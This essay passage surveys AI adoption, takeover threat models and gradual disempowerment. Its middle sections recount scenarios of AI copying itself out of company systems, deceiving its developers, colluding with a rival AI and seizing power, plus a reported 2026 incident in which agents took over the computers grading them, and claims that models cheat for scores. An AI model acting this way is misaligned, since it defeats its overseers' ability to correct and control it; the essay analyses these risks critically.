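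When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after the technology had been available for some forty years, once owners had put a small motor on each machine, rearranged the building around the flow of work and trained people to run the factory differently.

AI is spreading quite fast in 2026, with little effect on profits so far. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. If the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, that will take about three and a half years.

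Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Neither survey shows how deeply firms use AI. A company may count as a user because its marketing department drafts emails with a chatbot.

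The 37% may be flat because firms have added AI without reorganizing their work around it, as many factories first did with electric motors. The gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between coding activity and software releases fits this explanation. The newest agents may also have become useful too recently to affect annual profits. Or competition may be forcing firms to pass the savings on to customers, in which case profits would understate the benefits. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they are consistent with both decades of slow diffusion and a sharp rise in the next year or two.

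AI needs no new wires or machines in the workplace, because it arrives over the internet on computers that people already own. Many people object that it will therefore spread much faster than electricity did, and they are partly right. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas only 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models. Narayanan and Kapoor find this comparison misleading. A personal computer cost a lot of money, while trying a chatbot is free, and most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

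The figures on working hours are two years old and predate agents that can work for hours without help. Such agents also strengthen the objection, because they can do some of the work of adopting AI. When a firm bought a new computer system in the 1990s, it often spent far more on consultants, custom software and training than on the machines. An agent can write the software that connects an old database to a new program, read the manuals and answer the staff's questions, whereas electric motors could not help anyone rearrange a factory. This could shorten a delay that has held back every earlier general-purpose technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons are weaker.

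New firms can also skip adoption. A start-up that relies on agents from its first day has no old procedures to change, and if it is much cheaper than its rivals, customers can switch to it faster than the rivals can reorganise. This is likely to happen first in software, marketing and similar services, where anyone can set up a business and mistakes do little harm.

Putting a right answer into practice is especially hard in a hospital, a bank or a power station. The delays there come partly from bad organisation, which AI could improve, and partly from rules that require someone to check before anything dangerous happens. An AI agent can prepare an application to a drug regulator in minutes, but the regulator's staff still have to read it. They could let another AI read it, and perhaps make the decision too. That would solve the problem sooner, but by removing people from one more decision.

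## How machines would have to take control

People who save time by letting AI make a decision give up a little control on purpose. The more familiar fear is that AI will take control against people's wishes, which would require several things to happen in turn. Someone would have to build AI systems that can plan and act in the world, and people would have to put them to work. The systems would need to have goals that differ from ours, and more power would have to help them reach those goals. People would then have to fail to correct the problem, and the loss of control would have to be permanent.

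### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of this chain of events, in which AI seeks power that nobody meant it to have and thereby permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers systems that make plans and carry them out, and that understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. These systems also outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

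| Step, by 2070 | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive anyway | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
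| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The takeover happens at the fifth step, and the sixth concerns whether it would be an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity. Carlsmith put the overall risk of such a catastrophe at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

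He rightly calls these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. An average of 46% per step gives 1%, and an average of 86% gives 40%. Neither average would seem absurd for a single step.

The first two steps are more likely now than they were in 2021. Companies already sell agents that plan over many steps, and they spend enormous sums improving them. Treating both steps as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives a risk of just under 10%.

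The third step is about goals. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so during training they reward something they can measure. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Neither agent was dangerous, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such simple ones.

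An AI would have reason to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer or collect keys will do better with more money and computing power, and it can do neither once someone has switched it off. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same means. It would make an AI accident unlike other accidents, such as nuclear contamination, which, as Carlsmith points out, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

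He doesn't assume that an AI seeking power would get it. He expects smaller failures first, perhaps AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. He thinks people might contain these failures and respond with product recalls, laws and international agreements. Similarly, countries such as the US cut back on nuclear power after a few well-known accidents.

But correction could fail. AI might improve so quickly that nobody has time to learn from the early failures. Safe systems might cost more or work less well, so careful companies would lose business to careless ones. Or an AI might behave well for years after its release because open revolt isn't yet worth the risk. It would need to know a good deal about its own position to do this, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a separate condition, that some systems know they are AI and whether they are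 still in training.

### Whether the answer is too low or too high

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called that number "much too low". In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (writing as So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

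Soares objects that Carlsmith's argument treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, so each extra step makes it look less likely. Soares thinks most possible futures end in ruin, and that many things have to go right for people to avoid it. If six independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 26%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 26% if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if survival does.

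Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead when the steps have a common cause. Imagine that we live in either a careless world or a careful one, with equal probability. In the careless world, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and in the careful world each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world this is should give each step 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because once the first step has happened we are probably in the careless world, and the chance of each later step is well above 50%.

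Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith was aware of the problem. His probabilities are conditional, so in principle they account for what the earlier steps would teach us, though he admits that this is hard to imagine properly. He also redid the calculation with three steps instead of six and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), but he doesn't claim this proves much, since he was already used to the first set of numbers. He regards his figure as a lower bound, because AI could take over without going through every step.

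The opposite mistake is to find a long story more convincing because it has more detail. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people rated a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, even though the second includes the first. A vivid account of a takeover may mislead readers in the same way. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith responded to the worry about multiplying by saying that when an argument isn't divided into steps, readers can miss how many things need to be true.

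The number of steps in the argument matters less than which steps a takeover could happen without. Strong incentives to build capable agents clearly exist, so that step no longer lowers the estimated risk much. But this kind of takeover still requires an AI with a goal it would take power from people to achieve, and people failing to stop it. Soares's 90% estimate requires both to be very likely, and the argument's structure can't show that they are.

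### A rapid takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of a rapid takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it goes like this.

1. A company leaves its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems with an enormous number of chips. While it works, Sable concludes that it would do better with more resources and less supervision. The company's staff can't follow its reasoning, so they don't notice.
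2. The company puts Sable to work for customers, and Sable gets a copy of itself onto computers that the company doesn't control.
3. The copy acquires money and gets people to do things for it, many of whom have no idea that they are working for an AI.
4. It starts a pandemic. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace the missing workers, so they supply it with more computing power and more machines.
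5. Sable uses these to become far more intelligent and to develop technology that replaces everything people did for it. Humanity dies out as Sable uses the planet for its own purposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this scenario as a forecast, because they think the details are unpredictable even though the ending isn't. They compare it to a chess game between a beginner and a champion, in which the beginner can't guess the champion's moves but knows who will win. But chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board. An escaped AI would start with very little, and even a chess champion can lose to a decent amateur after giving up a queen and both rooks. The AI would also see only part of the world in which it had to act.

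Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines another rapid route, from Paul Christiano. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his scenario, AI research speeds up sharply, and a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies, all more capable than people, then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the US government. This route requires an intelligence explosion but not a pandemic. Christiano thinks it could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months unless people act quickly to prevent it.

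### A takeover through trust

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeover in which the AI mostly behaves well and there is hardly any fighting. Even so, Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced Kokotajlo to New York Times readers by asking when Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, would be operational.

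In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and each model helps to build the next. In autumn 2027, staff find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. They could stop using it, but a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The scenario has two endings from this point.

In the dark ending, the company applies a quick fix and carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 gives the government such good advice that officials come to rely on it, and they see no sign that anything is wrong. To stay ahead of China, they let it direct new industrial zones where robots build more robots. China's AI has risen in much the same way. The two systems negotiate a peace treaty and, like the rival machines that Good imagined, agree to give way to a joint successor, which secretly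 serves neither country. Many people have lost their jobs by now, but they are rich and fairly content. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills them.

In the other ending, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. People keep control, although a small committee ends up with much of it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce a longer proposal by the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo presents as a plan, not a prediction.

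Different precautions would stop the two kinds of takeover. Sable's plan fails if it can't get out of the company's computers. Agent-5 doesn't have to escape, because people keep giving it more to run. But its takeover takes years, depends on many decisions that people could make differently, and works only if nobody proves the deception in time.

### Whether an AI would want power

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't determine the end. The two go together in humans because our ancestors evolved by competing with one another, but nobody has to build an AI with a wish to dominate.

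People who worry about a takeover accept most of this. They expect AI to seek power as a means to some other goal, not for its own sake. Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't determine goals also implies that an AI with bad goals won't necessarily outgrow them. Carlsmith notes, for example, that an AI built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets cleverer.

Thorstad's objection is harder to answer because he grants that power is useful. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals, and some can limit how it pursues the others. An agent can also seek some power without seeking all of it, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on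 the much stronger claim that many kinds of AI would seek power to the point of disempowering everyone.

No mathematical argument has closed this gap so far. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show in 2021 that, in a simplified model, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, which an agent can't do once it is shut down. Thorstad argues that this falls well short of the stronger claim, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory formal argument that power is useful for nearly every goal. Turner himself nonetheless puts the chance of doom at 25%, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

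Whether AI has scruples like Thorstad's is partly a factual question. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, citing the right moral reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a blunter version of the point from the investor Marc Andreessen, who finds it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that it follows a rule blindly.

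This is partly right. A model trained on most of what people have written knows that nobody wants a cure for cancer on those terms, so Russell's example looks dated. But an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a skilled fraudster understands the law without intending to obey it. A model's answers to a philosopher about an imaginary case also may not predict what it does when its actions affect its own score.

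*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures in which Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If he is right, a model can be less scrupulous than its answers suggest. But cheating on a test is far from seeking control over everyone, for which the evidence is much weaker.

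### Whether capability brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor object for a different reason: a capable AI isn't necessarily a powerful one. In the original *AI as Normal Technology* essay, they treat power as the ability to change one's surroundings and argue that people should worry about power rather than intelligence. An AI could be brilliant and still have no access to anything important.

Carlsmith gives them some support, although he ends up much more worried. Intelligence was necessary for human power but not sufficient, although writers on AI often say that the fate of the chimpanzees is in our hands because we are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them, and an uneducated person alone in the forest would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. Much of what people can do depends on what they inherit from others, as Chollet argued about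 problem-solving.

If power is what matters, people can stay safe by limiting what AI systems can do. A company can restrict an agent to the files it needs, watch what it does and keep a way to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to be careful out of self-interest, and to trust an AI with important work only after it has done less important work reliably.

A record of reliable work gives little reassurance if the AI is waiting for a better opportunity to take control, and Agent-5 has a spotless record. Carlsmith thinks an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling services people want. It could also pay people, lobby governments, influence public debate or make threats, and many copies of one system might coordinate better than any group of people. Competition also discourages restrictions, because a company whose staff approve every step an agent takes will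 be slower than a competitor whose staff don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish capability from power, since even a very high benchmark score doesn't give a system control. But people are protected only while they keep power to themselves, and agents are more useful with more access. The growing use of agents suggests that many large firms are already granting that access.

### Electricity, chips and people

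Some people find the idea of a takeover silly because machines need us. Power stations need fuel and repairs, data centres need technicians, and chips come from a few factories with long supply chains. Robots are still too expensive to do most of this work. An AI that killed everyone this year would soon lose its electricity, and it would have made much the same mistake as Čapek's robots.

An AI's need for human labour is a good argument against early extermination, and in both stories Sable and Agent-5 need people until they have machines to replace them. It is a weaker argument against a takeover, because rulers commonly depend on the people they rule. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food, yet the peasants had very little say. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI to obtain human labour. Payment might be enough, since few electricians ask who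 ultimately owns the building they work in.

Because of this dependence, people could resist by cutting off the power. That would be easy with one data centre. If an AI had spread copies of itself widely enough, people might have to shut down the internet or destroy computers everywhere, and Carlsmith mentions this as an extreme case in which they might prefer to share control with it. Cutting the power therefore protects people more if they do it early, but a government that isn't sure whether anything is wrong will hesitate to take a step that would close hospitals and banks.

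The argument also has an economic form. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debates Prakash Narayanan (not the Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*), a podcast host who spent almost twenty years in investment banking and private equity. Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year, so he doesn't doubt that AI will be capable. But he says that somebody has to pay for every data centre and that AI has many players, so no single system can take control of the future.

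An AI that earns money could pay its own bills, or its customers would gladly pay them. Competition among many AI systems makes it harder for any one of them to take complete control, but it doesn't ensure that people stay in charge. Even without coordinating, the systems could harm people by competing for resources that people need.

### What happened in 2026

The clearest evidence about AI outside its makers' control comes from tests that went wrong, above all one in July that led to a break-in at Hugging Face. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, aiming to learn how OpenAI was grading them. According to Christiano and Wiblin, they ended up controlling the computers that ran the test. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, mentions other cases in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages despite a restriction or tried to plant malicious software. The incidents did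 fairly little direct harm but caused a great deal of public anger.

Christiano thinks the agents in the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as a real takeover attempt would. They had a goal that nobody intended, worked together, and gained control of the system that was supposed to judge them. He says the two main things missing were treating people as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. These are large omissions, and the second matters most if Thorstad is right that a wish for some control rarely grows into a wish for total control.

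thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises why Christiano still worries. A far more capable model in the same situation might take over so much of the company's systems that the company couldn't afford to undo it. thezvi thinks that many people will find this the hardest claim to believe, and he lists several ways in which such an incident could end well. The AI might get its score and lose interest, or decide against going further because of the risk. People might also notice in time. The agents of July were bad at covering their tracks, so people did notice.

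Other people, including some security specialists, attribute the incidents to ordinary carelessness. They point out that companies have known for decades how to isolate a dangerous program, yet OpenAI ran agents that could break into computers without isolating those agents adequately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree in their September essay. They say known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but warn that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

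Both readings can be true. The agents pursued a goal their makers hadn't intended, and the makers hadn't taken basic precautions. In Carlsmith's chain, the goals went wrong and people corrected the problem late, though the damage was a tiny fraction of his $1 trillion threshold. The readings differ on what should happen next. If carelessness was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once companies take those precautions. If training keeps producing models that pursue high scores above all else, better precautions will stop the clumsy attempts first, and the remaining ones will be harder to detect.

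### How likely people think it is

Nobody can calculate the probability of a takeover. Christiano says there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to draw on, so every figure is an opinion. Many people still give one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%, Prospect reports, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable". *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity loses control of its future during 2027.

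Prospect itself criticizes how the debate is framed, not the size of the numbers. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the news treats people in the industry as the only experts, and Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist, who fears that rules for an imagined future will distract from governing the AI that exists. The warning about whom to listen to is fair, but it doesn't show whether 10% is too high, and a government can regulate present harms while preparing for worse ones.

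Christiano now sees the risk of an AI takeover as much more urgent. In 2023 he put the overall chance at 22%, according to the website Longterm Wiki. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity in the next twelve months was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. In his lectures, he compared the risk of takeover on the fastest possible path to a coin flip, without limiting it to one year.

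If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, his estimates of 10% and 33% imply that people would lose control in roughly three out of ten cases in which superintelligence arrives that soon. His actual estimate for those cases is probably higher, since the 10% seems to allow for some slowing down and the 33% doesn't. Most of the urgency therefore comes from his view of how fast AI will improve, which rests partly on METR's study of Anthropic. He told Patel that he had underestimated the speed of progress in the past. Forecasters who have just corrected a mistake can overcorrect, and thezvi worries that some people are now doing so.

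Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". This is hard to take seriously from someone who also gives a 5% chance that silicon bodies will have replaced every human body by then. Arguments about data-centre bills can justify a low estimate, but not certainty about the next 24 years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years on a fixed stock of chips, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who debates him, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His 10–20% covers only one step towards takeover, but combining it with Christiano's implied three in ten gives a takeover risk of 3–6% over three years. Erdil might well choose a number lower than three in ten, because he and Kokotajlo also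 disagree about how kindly future AI would treat people. They agree that the world needs a plan.

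## How people would come to sit idle

In the dark ending of *AI 2027*, many people are out of work, rich and fairly content before the AI kills them. People could end up in much the same condition without any AI planning it. They would have to lose their paid work, the skills to do or judge that work, and their influence over firms and governments. One loss can lead to another, but the losses have different causes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

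### When machines leave people without work

Machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries, and most people of working age still have jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could break this pattern. Earlier machines made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex work. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. AI can increasingly work that out too, so it may also be able to do the next job a displaced worker turns to.

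People could still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. In the same way, AI would leave work for people as long as chips and electricity were scarce and had more valuable uses. But suppose anyone can run more AI cheaply. If an accountant needs two hours for a tax return and an AI does it for $4, the accountant can't charge more than $4, or $2 an hour. He could still find work at that wage, but it wouldn't be enough to live on.

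Wages may also rise for a long time before they fall. Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and a firm has 100 workers who can each do one task a day. They make ten products a day. If machines take over five of the tasks at almost no cost, all the workers can move to the other five and make 20 products a day. With one task left, they would make 100, and each worker would be ten times as productive as at the start. Once machines can do the last task too, the firm needs no workers.

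Wages can fall earlier if the machines have limited capacity. Suppose they can do each automated task only 30 times a day. With four tasks left, the workers make 25 products. With three left, they could do each task 33 times, but the machines stop at 30, so ten of the workers have nothing useful to add. Those ten compete for jobs with the other workers or with the machines, and pay drops towards what a machine costs. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete. A healthy labour market today is therefore weak evidence about what happens when automation is nearly complete.

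So far the labour market as a whole looks fairly healthy. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford updated their 2025 study under a title beginning "No Widespread Displacement". But they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 2025 study used payroll records and compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. Older workers in the same occupations had not suffered a similar decline.

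Other studies found little or no effect on workers in general. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of some 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out all but very small average effects. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only a little faster than during earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. Both studies used data from before the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the effects of those agents. They also don't contradict the Stanford study, because 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs are so small a part of the workforce that even a large effect on them would barely change the average.

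Employers can produce a gap of 19% by hiring fewer beginners, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic also had reasons besides AI to hire fewer beginners. If AI is the main cause, the pattern makes sense, because beginners tend to do well-defined tasks that someone else checks, and the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests suggest that AI is best at that kind of work.

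A firm that stops hiring beginners also stops training them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms invest less in a skill because they expect machines to acquire it. A student who expects AI to write all software in ten years may not study programming. If many students make the same choice, firms will be short of programmers and will need AI more. Expecting automation can therefore cause some of it, even if AI improves more slowly than people thought.

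Today's systems fall far short of what it would take to put nearly everyone out of work. Robots are still too expensive for most physical work, and much other work involves clients, colleagues or patients who may prefer a person. Even at its present level, AI could eliminate many office jobs over the next decade as firms learn to use it. That would be painful for the people who hold those jobs, but most of them could presumably find other work, perhaps at lower pay.

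*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how mass joblessness could become a catastrophe. Capable AI comes into wide use and pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. No AI system has to intend this. The last step requires a political failure as well as automation, because an economy in which machines do everything could easily feed everybody. Much of the remedy the paper proposes is also political, and involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

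### Losing practice

People can lose a skill while they still have the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without this software at four Polish centres that introduced it at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

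In a group of 1,000 patients, this would mean the doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer people. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and within a few months they seem to have got worse at something they had done thousands of times.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the fall may have other causes. The patients before and after were different people. The centres did many more examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. The confidence interval for the fall was roughly 2 to 11 percentage points, so the effect could be much smaller. And patients whose doctors use the software may still be better off, since in randomised trials doctors generally find more adenomas with it than without. The loss of skill would then hurt patients only when the software is missing or wrong.

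In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library the engineers didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used, and the group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

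The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most if their job is to check what an AI has written. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write everything tended to do badly. This comparison wasn't randomised, though, and keener engineers may have asked more questions. The trial was small, took about an hour, and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether someone who uses AI for five years ends up a worse engineer. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

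Losing a skill is often harmless. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, but that doesn't matter because calculators don't make mistakes that a person has to catch. AI does make such mistakes, so firms commonly have a person approve its work. Suppose an AI gets one decision in 200 wrong, and an official reviews 40 decisions a day. She will come across about one mistake a week. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.5% of the time and save hours each day. After a year of that, she may no longer be able to recognise a mistake.

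People who review AI's work can become inattentive without any further progress in AI. A moderately reliable system may hold a reviewer's attention less well than a bad one, whose frequent errors would keep her alert. Firms can guard against this by making staff do some of the work unaided, as airlines do with pilots, or by planting known errors in the work they review. Both methods use up some of the time that firms adopted AI to save.

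### Why a state looks after its citizens

An official who approves everything has kept her job but given up most of her influence. Kulveit and colleagues call the same process across a whole society *gradual disempowerment*. People lose influence through many separate decisions to let AI do the work and make the choices, without any revolt. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labour and thought to function. The second reason is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

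The argument is easiest to follow for a state.

1. *The state needs its citizens.* They do the work that it taxes, serve in its army, staff its offices and mostly obey the law without anyone forcing them to. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more responsive government to this dependence. A state that wants productive workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats need some support, and the paper suggests that investment in education helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.
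2. *Firms replace workers with AI.* Those that keep a person in every decision fall behind those that don't. The law may push in the same direction, since employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for AI.
3. *Tax revenue shifts from wages to profits.* Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American output for over a century. If output is 100 and the state takes 30% of all income, it collects 30, of which 18 comes from wages. Now let output triple while the share of wages drops to 10%. The state collects 90, of which only 9 comes from wages.
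4. *The state replaces its own staff.* AI handles tax returns, benefits, policing and perhaps much of the army. Officials and soldiers who might have refused an order are no longer there to refuse it.
5. *Ignoring citizens becomes cheap.* Before, a general strike would have cut off at least three-fifths of the state's revenue, and probably nearly all of it, since factories would have stopped as well. Now it costs a tenth. The companies that run the AI pay most of the taxes, so officials have more reason to listen to them.
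6. *Correction gets harder.* Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Elections may continue, but voters have less to bargain with and depend on AI for much of what they know.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, through benefits or shares in companies, but control less and less of what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to get necessities even though the economy looks wealthy. Entertainment might still be cheap in either case. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be irreversible, which would make it an AI takeover in the sense used here even if nobody went hungry.

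Its title says "incremental" because the process it describes needs no sudden jump in capability. But it needs AI that eventually outcompetes people at almost everything, including the physical work that robots can't yet do cheaply. Steps 3 and 5 depend on this, since a state can't neglect its workers while its economy still runs on their labour. Step 4 could begin with systems like today's, at least in offices, where AI can already read forms and draft decisions.

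Pensioners complicate the argument because they keep their political influence while doing little paid work and not serving in the army. Governments in rich democracies spend enormous sums on them and are afraid to cut their benefits, because older people vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who include their children and expect to be pensioners themselves, and that pensioners benefit from institutions built when the state needed everyone. Those institutions might not last if nobody worked.

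Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. The Gulf monarchies get much of their revenue from oil instead of from taxing their citizens, whom they treat generously but give little political say. This is close to relative disempowerment. Norway also grew rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its democracy was well established before it found any. If AI profits work like oil revenue, the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter as much as the money. But oil states still need people for most jobs, so neither example shows what happens at step 5.

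### Whether people would let it happen

In the steps above, citizens lose one source of power after another and do little about it. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers this unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He says both include only feedbacks that make matters worse and leave out those that would slow the process down, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws.

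Jedlička gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI use. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy. He therefore thinks it improbable that people everywhere would gradually lose power in the same way.

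He himself predicts what he calls a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligent AI, perhaps well before it exists. It resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, causing it to fail. People who fear a takeover may act strongly enough to prevent it. Or people may split into camps that depend on AI and camps that it has harmed, and fight each other.

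Jedlička is right that a scenario without opposition is incomplete, and the events of 2026 support him. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and that people marched in London in November against extinction by AI. But opposition may fail. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also says that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out.

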